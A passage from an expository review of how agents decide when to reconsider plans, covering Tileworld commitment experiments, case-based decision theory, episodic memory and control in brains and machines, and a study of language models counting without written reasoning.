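| Someone had turned the contrast off | Yes | Turn it up, which costs far less | Yes |
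| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair it, which is slightly better | No, deliberating cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but near the end of its life | Yes | Replace it as planned | No |
| A spare tube of another kind, which is worse | No | Use the tube Rosie brought | Yes |
| A spare tube that is slightly better and easy to compare | No | Use the spare | No |
| A spare tube that is slightly better, but comparing would displace important work | No | Use the spare | Yes |

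No override can be right in every case. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although this will waste time on some visits. An override that triggered less often would waste less time but miss some cheap repairs. Bratman and colleagues add that a perfect override would make deliberation pointless. If it reopened a plan only when deliberation would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent could skip the deliberation and adopt the new option every time.

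### A grid where tasks appear and vanish

The 1988 design did not specify the override's conditions. Pollack and Marc Ringuette built Tileworld in 1990 to study such choices. Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* describes the original version, in which an agent moves around a square grid with obstacles, pushing tiles into holes. Each hole covers one or more cells and has a score, which the agent earns by filling every cell in the hole. A new hole can appear while the agent is on its way to another. Pollack and Ringuette meant the grid as an abstract model of a robot delivering messages around an office.

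Their agent could deliberate by comparing estimates of what each hole was worth for the effort:

likely value = score / (distance to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles it needs)

The override used only the scores. It reopened the plan if the new hole's score exceeded the current target's by more than a threshold v. The following example, with invented numbers, shows what such a simple test can miss:

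| Hole | Score | Steps from agent | Steps from hole to tiles | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 8 | 3 | 1 | 8/5 = 1.6 |
| New hole with a high score | 12 | 4 | 2 and 3 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| New hole close by | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9/3 = 3 |

With v = 3, the agent reconsiders its plan for the high-scoring hole because that hole's score is 4 points higher than the current target's. It then works out the likely values and keeps its original target, so the deliberation gains nothing. The nearby hole is worth almost twice as much for the effort as the current target, but the agent ignores it because its score is only 1 point higher. Lowering v below 1 would make the agent consider this hole, but also many others that aren't worth it.

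### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to measure how much an agent gains by committing to its plans. Simari and Parsons describe the changes in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. There were no tiles, so the agent scored by walking to a hole. It always knew where the holes were, and it planned a route to one hole at a time.

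Kinny and Georgeff also replaced the override with a timer. A cautious agent reconsidered its plan after every step, a bold one only after finishing the plan, and an intermediate one after a fixed number of steps. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly and cautious ones did better when it changed very fast. He prefers to call the bold agents stubborn, since changing plans can also be bold.

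Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), ran a similar comparison on a 20 by 20 grid, with 25 trials for each setting. They varied the world's rate of change, from 1 to 80 steps for each step of the agent, and the agent's planning time, which was 0, 1, 2 or 4 time steps. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved. An agent that earned 300 of 500 available points would have an effectiveness of 0.6.

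When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds and the cautious one did better once the rate of change passed about 28. The experiment's settings help explain why. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 world steps. At a rate of 1, that was at least 240 of the agent's steps, and no square was more than 19 steps away, so an agent that set off for a new hole always arrived in time. At a rate of 28, a hole lasted only 9 to 34 of the agent's steps and a new one appeared about every five steps, so a bold agent might walk towards a hole that had gone while ignoring one beside its path.

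It is less clear why the bold agent wins in slow worlds when planning is free. Schut and Wooldridge say that it is better to stick with a plan if little is likely to change, but if reconsidering takes no time, this would seem to explain a draw rather than a lead. In their earlier experiments, the bold agent stayed ahead when planning was free, though by a negligible amount in very fast worlds. The exact crossing point is therefore best treated as specific to this set-up.

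Bold agents have a clearer advantage when planning takes time. Suppose a hole is six steps away and each plan takes four time steps. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 6 = 10 time steps. The cautious agent plans before every step and needs 6 × (4 + 1) = 30. At a rate of change of 28, a hole that has just appeared has a 94% chance of lasting long enough for the bold agent to reach it, but only a 17% chance for the cautious one. In the experiment, the cautious agent's performance fell the most when planning time increased.

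### Commitment helps most at middling speeds

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested commitment in a richer Tileworld, using a filter instead of a timer. The agent had to keep itself supplied with fuel, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for filling a hole with tiles of a matching shape, so it had more to deliberate about than the simplified agents did. Pollack compared 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination.

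More committed agents generally did better. The table shows the most committed agent's lead over the least committed one, in standard errors. A lead of about two or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Rate of change | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in standard errors | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Pollack explains the rise and fall by two effects that grow as the world speeds up. In a slow world, few new options come up and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so filtering saves little. In a faster world, the agent has more options to consider and less time for each, so filtering saves more. But each missed opportunity also matters more, because the agent can complete a smaller share of the tasks. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything, which left little room for a difference between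 them.

The most committed agent never fell significantly behind, unlike the bold agent in the test where planning took no time. One likely reason is that deliberation took time in Pollack's experiment, so the least committed agent lost time with every interruption. Another is that the most committed agent still occasionally reconsidered a plan before completing it, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent never did. The two experiments may also measure the rate of change on different scales, so a rate of 20 in one may not equal a rate of 20 in the other.

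### Reconsidering as a decision with its own cost

In all these experiments, the designer fixed the agent's level of commitment in advance. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to set it while running, since a designer may not know how fast the world will change. They borrowed a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as one more action. As in resource rationality, the agent deliberates if the expected improvement in what it does next outweighs the time lost, and otherwise takes the next step of its plan. This is meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) gives the example of a chess player asking whether an opening move is worth thinking about.

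To avoid the same regress as in choosing a construal, the agent only estimates the improvement. In Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge used a short rule. The agent keeps walking if

distance to its target < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

The agent uses the world's rate of change to estimate how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the target is six steps away and the average distance is ten. With one new hole, the agent would reconsider only if the target were more than ten steps away, so it keeps going. With two, the limit drops to five steps, so it stops to reconsider. The limit drops because each new hole makes it more likely that one of them is closer than the target.

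When planning took no time, this adaptive agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell to about the bold agent's. With a planning time of 4, it scored about the same as the bold agent with far fewer moves, which is an advantage if moving uses fuel. The adaptive agent was given the rate at which holes appear, and this rate never changed during a run. An agent in an unfamiliar world would have to learn the rate, and would make worse decisions until it had.

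The adaptive agent became less committed to its plans as planning took longer. This goes against the argument for settled plans, by which an agent should deliberate less when deliberation takes longer. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more happens in the world during a longer planning period, which makes it attractive to replan sooner. The Tileworld rule may also be part of the cause, because it compares only distances and numbers of holes, whereas the general model subtracts a penalty for planning time.

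Cariani makes a broader criticism of such rules. They ignore the scores of the holes and how close the new ones are, both of which bear on whether to reconsider. And since the agent is only running a quick test on its surroundings, describing this as reasoning about reasoning adds little. Cariani's alternative returns to the override and gives it several tests, one for each feature that the agent can assess at almost no cost. An option reopens the plan if, on at least one feature,

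value for the new option − value for the current plan > threshold for that feature

Pollack and Ringuette's test of scores is a special case of this approach. In the earlier example, a second test that reopens the plan for any hole more than one step closer would catch the nearby hole, which is two steps closer than the target. The approach also works outside Tileworld, wherever some features of an option are easy to assess. But Cariani has not tested it in simulations. With many features, most new options will probably be better on at least one, so unless the thresholds are high, the agent will reconsider almost as often as a cautious one.

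All these comparisons are between rules of thumb. Simari and Parsons instead compared committed agents with optimal planning, which works out the best move for every possible arrangement of holes. On an n × n grid, the agent can be on any of n² squares and each square may or may not have a hole, which gives n² × 2^(n²) states. A 4 × 4 grid has about a million, a 5 × 5 grid has 839 million, and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10³². They could therefore compute exact solutions only for very small grids. For larger ones they used approximations, such as considering only the few closest holes. On a 7 × 7 grid, these approximations did better than an agent that commits to one hole and adapts how often it reconsiders. On a 20 × 20 grid, the committed agent did better. It needs no preparation, and its planning time grows only in proportion to the size of the world.

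### Is it rational to follow a plan one would now reject?

Many philosophers would object that good average scores don't make a particular act rational. For example, suppose Rosie walks past a spare tube that is slightly better than the one in the toolbox. Rosie would choose the spare if Rosie compared the two, so using the toolbox tube seems to go against Rosie's own goals.

Bratman replies by judging the habit instead of the single act. As Cariani explains, Bratman holds that keeping a plan without thinking about whether to reconsider it is rational if this comes from general habits that are reasonable to have, and that habits are reasonable if they have good consequences overall. Richard Holton, a philosopher who writes about resolutions, defends a similar view: it can be rational not to reconsider a resolution, even if the person would abandon it after reconsidering. The objection relies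 on what Rosie would have decided after deliberating, but Rosie can't find that out without spending the time that the habit is meant to save.

Whether this defence succeeds depends on the figures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparing the tubes takes five minutes and that the spare would save 20 minutes of work on one visit in ten. Always comparing would take five minutes per visit to save an average of two, so ignoring spares saves three minutes per visit on average. Rosie loses 15 minutes by following this policy on a visit when the spare would have helped, but that is no reason to give it up, because Rosie can't tell in advance which visit that will be.

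Now suppose the supplier improves the spares, so that they save 20 minutes on half of all visits. Comparing the tubes would then save ten minutes on average and take five, so the policy now loses five minutes per visit. Following it is no longer reasonable for anyone who knows about the change, but Rosie may not know. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could make its override more sensitive after noticing too many missed opportunities, but an agent that never looks at the spares won't notice the opportunities it misses. Comparing the tubes on one visit in 20 would take an average of 15 seconds per visit and would eventually reveal the improvement.

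The defence is also weaker once an agent has done the thinking. If a colleague tells Rosie that the spare is better and ready to use, ignoring the advice saves no deliberation. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman distinguishes a restricted version of this defence, which judges only unreflective behaviour by the value of the habit, from an unrestricted one. He argues that the restricted version is better for reflective people, who should not follow a policy for its own sake when they can see that it gives the wrong answer. But he conjectures that the unrestricted version may suit the design of an artificial planner with limited resources. A designer chooses one set of habits for every situation the planner will meet, and may accept some bad results in return for better ones overall.

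A different objection is that adopting a plan cannot by itself create a reason to follow it. If it could, someone with no good reason to move to another city could acquire one just by deciding to go. Bratman's account avoids this objection because a plan affects which options the agent compares, but doesn't count as an extra reason for the chosen one. When an override reopens the plan, the agent should decide between the options on their merits, giving no weight to its earlier choice.

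What the agent has done since adopting the plan may still matter. Cariani gives the example of someone who has bought train tickets and booked a hotel to see a Broadway musical, and then hears that a favourite artist is playing near home. The bookings give the musical an advantage it lacked before. But if a friend had made them as a surprise, the person would have the same reason to go without ever having planned the trip.

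## Choosing by remembered cases

An agent can store what happened to it without working out a rule, a plan or a value. For example, someone choosing a restaurant may pick one because they remember a good evening at a similar place. Storing such a memory takes almost no computation. Most of the computation happens later, when the agent finds the memories relevant to a choice and decides how much weight to give each.

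### Adding up similar cases

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, propose a simple rule for this. A remembered case has three parts: a problem q, the act a that the person chose, and the result r. When a new problem p comes up, the person scores each act by

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The sum runs over the remembered cases in which the person chose act a. Here s(p, q) is the similarity between the old problem and the new one, and u(r) is the utility of the result. The person chooses the act with the highest score.

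Suppose someone remembers trying act A twice and act B once:

| Act | Similarity of the old problem | Utility of the result | Similarity × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |

A scores 4.2 and B scores 3.6, so the person chooses A. A scores higher because its mediocre second result adds to its total, even though B did as well as A's better attempt, on a problem more like the present one. Gilboa and Schmeidler also formulated a version that divides each score by the total similarity of the cases that contribute to it. A then scores 4.2/1.3 = 3.23 and B scores 3.6/0.9 = 4, so the person chooses B.

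The averaged version has the same form as the exemplar model that estimated a coin's position from remembered positions. Bhui, in *Case-Based Decision Neuroscience* (2018), points out that this average is also the expected result of recalling a single case, if the chance of recalling each case is proportional to its similarity. In the example, the person would value A at 4 with probability 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 and at 2 otherwise, which averages 3.23. If similar cases come to mind by association, a person who recalls only one doesn't have to compare the current problem with every case in memory, but their choice will then vary with the case they recall.

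The 1995 rule gives a score of zero to any act the person has never tried. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, admit that this is often implausible, since someone who once owned a house in a neighbourhood will judge another house there partly by that experience. They therefore extend the rule to measure similarity between problem-act pairs. For instance, a New York driver who keeps left is doing much the same thing as a London driver who keeps right, since each is on the wrong side of the road.

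Bhui gives the example of a traveller choosing between Paris and Sydney, having visited neither. The traveller remembers Montreal (utility 5), Los Angeles (6) and Vancouver (10). Their similarities to Paris are 0.8, 0 and 0.5, and to Sydney 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. Paris scores 4 + 0 + 5 = 9 and Sydney scores 0.5 + 3 + 5 = 8.5, so the traveller flies to Paris. Taking the similarity-weighted average instead would again reverse the choice, because Paris would score 6.9 and Sydney 7.7.

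### The aspiration level

Whether a mediocre result counts for or against an act depends on where the person sets zero utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this zero point the aspiration level. A result at this level makes the person neither happy nor sad, and any result below it counts against the act.

Suppose the person with acts A and B raises the aspiration level to h. This subtracts h from every utility, so the scores become 4.2 − 1.3h for A and 3.6 − 0.9h for B. An untried act C still scores zero.

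| Aspiration level | A | B | C (never tried) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0 | B |
| 5 | −2.3 | −0.9 | 0 | C |

If a person's aspiration level is low, every acceptable result raises their rating of an act, and they tend to stay with what they have used most. If the level is high, repeated disappointments lower their rating of familiar acts until something new looks better.

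A low aspiration level can therefore stop a person from looking for anything better. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996) explain in *Case-Based Optimization* that once some acts reach the aspiration level, the person chooses only among those and doesn't experiment with the others. Suppose A always gives a utility of 4 and B always gives 10. Someone with an aspiration level of 3 who tries A first gains one point of credit every time, so they keep choosing A and never discover B.

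Now suppose the aspiration level starts at 12. A scores −8 after one try, so the person tries B, which scores −2. If the aspiration level then falls to 10, the best average so far, B scores 0 and A scores −6, so the person stays with B. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove a general result for aspiration levels that are both realistic and ambitious. A realistic level moves towards the best average result so far, and an ambitious one starts high or keeps rising above that average from time to time. A person with such a level will eventually choose only acts that maximise expected utility, either with very high probability or, if the level keeps rising, with certainty. But the same problem has to recur for long enough, and people often rely on similar cases because their problem has not come up before.

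### Choosing without states or probabilities

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires much more information. The person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and works out what each act would lead to in each state. The best act is the one with the highest average utility. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change which act is best, so the theory has no aspiration level.

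*Case-Based Decision Theory* (Eichberger and Guerdjikova, 2020), a review with the same title as the original paper, uses the example of a chief executive hiring an assistant. One candidate may be dishonest, and another may be good with paperwork but bad with customers. To list the states, the executive would have to imagine every situation in which some trait of a candidate might matter and decide how each candidate would do in it. Asking for references is more realistic. A reference is a record of a past case, and the executive can weight it by how similar the old job was to the new one.

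The executive gives up comparing acts on equal terms. Expected utility theory evaluates every act over the same states, but the 1995 rule scores each act only on its own record. Suppose a commuter has walked to work only on dry days and taken the bus only on wet ones. Walking will have the better record, and on a wet morning it may get the higher score unless the commuter gives dry days a low similarity. Someone who thinks about how each choice would go in the rain avoids this mistake.

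Engineers have successfully reused similar past cases where they lacked a good model. Bhui describes Clavier, a program that the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed used to arrange parts in a large pressurised oven. Nobody fully understood how the oven heated, and the same load rarely came up twice because the designs kept changing. Clavier adapted layouts that had worked for similar loads. It was useful even with few stored cases, and as it gathered more, it came to perform nearly as well as the shop's most experienced operator.

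An agent may also do best by changing methods. Bhui reports a model by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler in which an agent reasons with probabilities until something unexpected happens. The agent then relies on cases and simple rules until it has enough data to build a new probabilistic model.

### How much depends on similarity

The obvious objection is that the predicted choice depends too heavily on the similarity values. If the similarity of A's first case were 0.6 instead of 0.8, A would score 3.4 and the person would choose B. A critic could say that almost any choice can be explained after the fact by picking suitable similarities. Hahn and Chater quote the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack".

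People's sense of similarity can also be superficial. In a study by Gilovich that Bhui describes, professional sportswriters and football coaches rated the prospects of fictitious young players. Players who had won an award named after a famous professional got higher ratings if that professional had played the same position, although this has no bearing on their ability.

One reply is to infer similarity from a person's choices, as economists do with subjective probability. In *Utility in Case-Based Decision Theory*, Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) prove that both the utilities and the similarities behind a person's choices can be inferred from those choices if they meet certain consistency conditions. One condition is that if two separate sets of past cases each favour candidate a over candidate b, the two sets together must also favour a. Another is that enough repetitions of the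 evidence for a must outweigh any other memory. A voter who would never elect a convicted embezzler, however many good deeds the candidate had done, breaks this second condition, so no choice of similarities can make the rule fit that voter.

Testing the conditions requires knowing what the same person would choose with different hypothetical memories, which is awkward because every real choice adds a case to the person's memory. Bleichrodt and colleagues, whose study Bhui reviews, asked people to bet on the rise in value of Dutch property, given different sets of imagined past prices. The choices generally met the conditions, and the test required no assumptions about which properties people considered similar.

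Researchers can also answer the critic by setting the similarities before looking at the choices. Bhui describes an experiment by Grosskopf and colleagues in which people chose how much a company should produce. People saw five symbols representing the market conditions, along with a few past cases. The researchers measured similarity by the number of symbols that two cases had in common. The case-based rule predicted people's choices better than a rule of repeating whatever had earned the most in the past. Pape and Kurtz found that a program following the theory correctly predicted which classification problems people find harder and how fast they learn. Adding up the cases fitted these data better than averaging them.

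These replies show that the theory has content, but not that a person's sense of similarity predicts outcomes well. A physician might improve their sense of similarity by checking which features of past patients, such as age or blood pressure, predicted how well a treatment worked. *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2019) studies this kind of learning. With many observations and few relevant features, there is a single best similarity function. With fewer observations or more features, there are often several equally good ones, and finding even one can be computationally hard.

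Learning similarity also conflicts with the condition about combining two sets of cases. The combined set may reveal that a different feature matters, which changes the weight of every old case.

People must also decide how broadly to apply a case. If someone judges a lottery with a 5% chance of winning by averaging their experience of lotteries with chances of 5%, 10% and 15%, they will put the chance at about 10%. Similarly, averaging experience of 85%, 90% and 95% chances will make a 95% chance seem like 90%. *Perception of probabilities in situations of risk* (2010) uses this mechanism to explain why people overvalue low probabilities and undervalue high ones. The error disappears as memory grows if the person also becomes stricter about what counts as similar, but not otherwise. Statisticians do the same when they average over nearby data points, narrowing the range as they get more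 points.

### Replaying one good episode

Gilboa and Schmeidler's basic rule covers a single choice, but many tasks require a series of choices before any reward arrives. In *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007), Lengyel and Dayan asked why anyone should rely on the memory of one event in such a task, when statistics from many events contain more information.

Lengyel and Dayan argue that using the statistics takes too much computation. The number of possible paths grows so fast with each step that a planner has to take shortcuts such as pruning, which add errors to its estimates of how good each action is. Lengyel and Dayan represent all such errors as random noise.

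Noise does the most harm when the agent has little experience. Suppose two actions are really worth 4 and 0. After one try of each, a careful planner may estimate them at 1 and 0 because it has little evidence that they differ. If its shortcuts add errors with a standard deviation of 2 to each estimate, it will pick the worse action 36% of the time. Once it has enough experience to estimate the values at 4 and 0, the same errors will make it pick the worse action only 8% of the time.

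Cached values don't solve this problem, because they take many experiences to learn. Lengyel and Dayan propose a third method, episodic control, in which the agent repeats what worked before:

1. After a reward larger than it would have expected at the outset, the agent stores the sequence of states and actions that led to it.
2. When it reaches a state in a stored sequence, it takes the action it took then.
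3. If several stored sequences contain the state, it follows the one that earned the most.

One study compared an episodic controller with two planners in randomly generated tasks. Each task had two steps and four actions per state, and the average rewards at the end varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5. One planner had noise in its estimates. The other had none, and its performance was the most any agent could achieve with the same experience. The agents learned from exploration that sampled every action in every state equally often.

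With little experience, the episodic controller earned more reward than the noisy planner. Its lead lasted longer as Lengyel and Dayan raised the number of states that could follow each action from two to three and then four. How long the lead lasted also depended on the amount of noise, which they admit they chose arbitrarily. They argue that the advantage still matters because even very small amounts of noise are nearly catastrophic for a planner in complicated tasks.

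The episodic controller improved very little with further experience, and the noisy planner eventually overtook it. One reason is that the controller repeats the action that led to its best result, which may have been luck. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise to nothing, while another always leads to 4. An agent that once got the 10 will keep choosing the first action, for an average reward of 1. More experience doesn't help, because 10 is still the largest reward it remembers. A planner would learn that the averages are 1 and 4.

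Adding up cases would also correct this mistake, because it counts the failures. With an aspiration level of 3, the lucky result adds 7 to the first action's score and each failure subtracts 3, so the score becomes negative after three failures. Lengyel and Dayan suggest that a smarter episodic controller could remove unfortunate sequences from its memory.

They expect an agent to do best by relying first on episodes, then on a model, and finally on cached values. In some tasks, there is hardly any stage at which the model works best. Memory for single events may also stay useful in a world that keeps changing, because the agent never gets much experience of the world as it is now. But the stored sequences can also become outdated as the world changes, and these simulations didn't test that.

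The tasks were also simpler than most real ones, since the agent could never return to a state within a task and didn't have to choose between exploring and earning rewards. Bhui cites later work at Google DeepMind in which episodic control did better than other leading methods at video games when experience was limited, so the early advantage isn't confined to small artificial tasks. Some language-model agents also keep an external memory of past attempts.

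### Reminding people of a single choice

Lengyel and Dayan point out that episodic control is hard to distinguish from planning in people's behaviour, since the person has the outcome in mind in both cases. It is easier to distinguish from learning a running average. Bornstein, Khaw and colleagues (2017) distinguished them in two experiments in *Reminders of past choices bias decisions for reward in humans*.

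For the first, they reanalysed the choices of 20 people who had each played four virtual slot machines 300 times. The average payoff of each machine drifted slowly. One model of their choices keeps a running average for each machine, which is a cached value. The other recalls a single past reward from each machine. Both use the same numbers:

weight of the i-th most recent reward = α(1 − α)^(i−1)

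In the first model, these are the weights in the average. In the second, they are the probabilities of recalling each reward.

Suppose α is 0.7, and a machine paid 20 points last time and 90 every time before. Its running average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 90 = 41. If a second machine always pays 60, a person who compares averages will usually choose the second machine, but a person who recalls one reward from each will, 30% of the time, remember a 90 from the first machine and tend to choose it.

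The recall model fitted better for all 20 people. The log Bayes factor averaged 8.9 per person, or odds of about 7,000 to one. Versions that used several recalled rewards did no better than the version that used one, so people may need to recall very little to make such choices. But comparing overall fit can't show which rewards people recalled, or whether they recalled any.

Bornstein and colleagues therefore tried to control what people remembered. In the second experiment, people made 130 choices between two slot machines. Each choice produced a ticket with a unique photograph of an everyday object, and then a win or a loss of $5. On 32 occasions between choices, people saw a photograph and said whether they had seen it before. Six of these photographs were new, and 26 came from earlier tickets, an average of 39 trials back.

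People became more likely to choose the blue machine next if the photograph reminded them of winning on it, and more likely to choose red if it reminded them of losing on blue. The effect was clearly larger than chance would produce (P = 0.0009), and about as large as the effect of a reward received two or three trials earlier. A running average predicts no effect, because the photograph contains no new information about the machines. The recall model fitted better than the running average for 19 of the 21 people in the analysis.

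Bornstein and colleagues recruited 30 people but excluded seven who chose the same machine more than 90% of the time in either half and two who did badly on the photographs. They also encouraged everyone to memorise the tickets, by asking them to imagine putting each one in a particular pocket and by making the final payment depend on a memory test. People may rely less on single memories without such encouragement. The first experiment gave no encouragement, so it avoids this problem, but its evidence is less direct.

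It is also unclear how the reminder affected the choice. People might recall the old result when they choose, or the reminder might adjust a running average as if they had just received the reward again. A model that mixed the two gave inconclusive results.

This influence probably didn't help people choose. Each machine's chance of winning drifted between 30% and 70%, so a result from 39 trials earlier was a poor guide to its current chance. With α = 0.7, even a reward from 20 choices ago has a weight of less than one in a billion. A reminder can make an old result count far more than it should. According to *Reinstated episodic context guides sampling-based decisions for reward*, recalling one choice also lets other decisions made in the same context influence the present one.

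### The hippocampus and deliberation

When people deliberate, they may be recalling several cases one after another. People judging which way a cloud of dots is moving seem to add up noisy visual evidence until they have enough to decide. Many choices based on preference follow similar patterns, though they involve no new visual evidence. Shadlen and Shohamy (2016) propose that the evidence in these choices consists of samples from memory. This could explain why people take longer to choose between two nearly equal options, since they would need more samples to tell them apart.

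The hippocampus is the obvious candidate for such a process, because people need this part of the brain to form memories of single events. Bhui reviews a study by Foerde and colleagues in which people learned from feedback that came after either one second or seven. People with amnesia from damage to the region around the hippocampus learned as well as healthy people when the feedback came quickly, but badly when it was delayed. People with Parkinson's disease, which impairs a different learning system, showed the opposite pattern. Storing a case requires linking an act to a result that may come later, and making this link seems to require the hippocampus.

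Brain scans give less direct evidence. In a study by Barron and colleagues, people valued unfamiliar combinations of familiar foods, such as an avocado and raspberry smoothie. Activity in the hippocampus was related to how they combined the values of the foods. Another study found that as people learned to classify things, activity moved from the region around the hippocampus to the striatum, an area involved in habits. This fits the idea that people start with episodes and end with cached values, but Lengyel and Dayan note that nobody had tested whether people plan with a model in between. Bornstein and colleagues reanalysed scans of two other areas, which respond to reward, so the scans don't show that the hippocampus supplied the samples.

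How much people use their memories also depends on what they have just seen. Duncan and Shohamy (2016), in *Memory States Influence Value-Based Decisions*, found that past events influenced people's choices more after a familiar image than after a new one, even with a delay between the image and the choice. This may be because seeing something new puts the brain into a state for storing memories, while seeing something familiar puts it into one for retrieving them.

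### When to retrieve a memory

An agent that could control when it retrieves memories would not be swayed by every chance reminder. In *A neural network model of when to retrieve and encode episodic memories*, Lu, Hasson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to learn when retrieval helps.

A visit to a coffee shop illustrates the network's task. The day of the week determines who is serving, the weather determines that person's mood, and the customer's sleepiness determines the drink. At each step, the network observes one of these features and has to predict what comes next. If the relevant feature has already appeared, the network can keep it in working memory. If the weather appears only after the question about mood, the network needs a memory of an earlier event in the same situation. In the simulations, each event had 16 steps with four possible states at each, so it could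 unfold in more than four billion ways, far too many to memorise.

The network stores snapshots of its working memory. During retrieval, the snapshots compete based on their similarity to its current state, and the network adds a weighted mixture of them back to working memory. A gate controls how strongly the mixture is added, and the network learns when to open it by trial and error. It receives a reward for a correct prediction, a penalty for a wrong one, and neither for answering "don't know".

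These rewards determine when a memory is worth using. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and there are four possible answers. An agent with no relevant information should say "don't know", because guessing would earn 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average. Now suppose it retrieves a memory that has probability m of coming from the right situation. The right memory gives the right answer, and a wrong one is correct a quarter of the time by luck, so

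probability of a correct answer = m + (1 − m)/4

This exceeds one half only if m is more than 1/3. With m = 0.2, the agent would lose 0.2 per question on average by trusting the memory. If a wrong answer lost 4 instead of 1, m would have to exceed 0.73. A misleading memory does harm by leading the agent to give a confident wrong answer when it could have said "don't know" without losing anything.

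Retrieval is safer if the agent first waits to see more features. Suppose it has stored 100 unrelated events as well as the right one, and each feature has four equally likely values. After one feature, about 25 of the unrelated events still match. After three, one or two match, and after five, usually none do. But the agent can't use the right memory while it waits, so it shouldn't wait longer than the risk of a wrong match requires. A larger store can call for more caution because more unrelated events will match by chance.

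Lu and colleagues found that their network learned to retrieve memories mainly when it was uncertain about what would come next. Giving it the option of a "don't know" response made it retrieve later.

Their results fit an earlier brain-imaging study by Chen and colleagues, who showed people an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in two parts. Some people watched both parts in a row, some had a day's break between them, and some saw only the second part. During the first two minutes of the second part, activity in the hippocampus and the cortex was strongly linked in the people who had taken a break. The link was much weaker in the others, who either still had the first part in mind or had no memory of it to retrieve. This evidence is indirect, because a link in activity doesn't show which memories people retrieved or whether these improved their predictions.

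### When to store one

Lu and colleagues found that the network predicted later events better when it stored a snapshot only at the end of an event than when it also stored one partway through. A snapshot from the middle lacks the features that appeared later, so it is harder to tell apart from snapshots of other events and less useful even when it comes from the right one. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people are also more likely to store memories at the ends of events.

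Lu and colleagues set these storage policies by hand and compared them, so the network learned when to retrieve but not when to store. It also didn't have to detect where one event ended and the next began. The best policy will depend on the task. For example, someone who may have to leave a film halfway through has good reason to store what has happened so far.

An agent can also choose which memories to store by their results. Lengyel and Dayan's episodic controller stores only sequences that earned more reward than expected. This keeps the store small, but leaves the agent with no record of the times when the same actions failed. People, however, seem to store bad surprises as well as good ones. Lu and colleagues cite extensive evidence that people are more likely to store events that differ strongly from what they predicted.

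## Language models that store and reuse past reasoning

Designers of language-model agents face the same choices about what to store and when to retrieve it. A language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many recent models can write out reasoning steps before answering. This often improves the answer, but it takes time and computation, and a model given the same problem again will normally write out the steps again.

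Language models can keep the results of past reasoning in three ways. Training can build them into the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. An agent can save plans or lessons as text in an external store. A model can also work through a document before anyone asks about it and keep notes for later questions.

### Reasoning learned into the weights

Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, tested whether models can do a simple computation without writing it out. They showed each model a series of letters, one per message, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. In the standard version there were 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. A model can solve the task by keeping a running total, adding 1 for one target letter and subtracting 1 for the other, and checking the sign at the end. This method gives every letter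 equal weight, wherever it comes in the series.

After the last letter, each of seven models either answered directly or wrote out reasoning first. Xue and colleagues scored the answers by the average of −log(probability given to the correct letter), so lower is better. A model that always gives both letters a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69. Direct answers scored close to this, usually slightly worse. A model can score worse than 0.69 without being wrong more than half the time, because the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a model that gives the correct letter 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half scores 1.20.

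The direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters and very little on those in the middle. When the models reasoned first, their answers improved and every letter had nearly equal influence. In the examples Xue and colleagues inspected, the models went back over the series and wrote down counts. Longer series took more reasoning tokens, and the models had to recount on every trial.

Xue and colleagues then had the models play ten games in one conversation without reasoning steps, and told them after each game whether they were right. The models' answers got worse while their confidence grew. Feedback within a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, and "correct" or "incorrect" gives little information about how to count, so the result leaves open whether training could teach models to answer without reasoning steps. Xue and colleagues suggest training a model to do this, then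 testing whether it needs less reasoning and can handle series of new lengths. They also cite a study that found a commercial model keeping a running count of characters to predict line breaks, so some models have learned some kinds of counting. The seven models tested used at most 12 billion parameters per token, and larger ones might do better.

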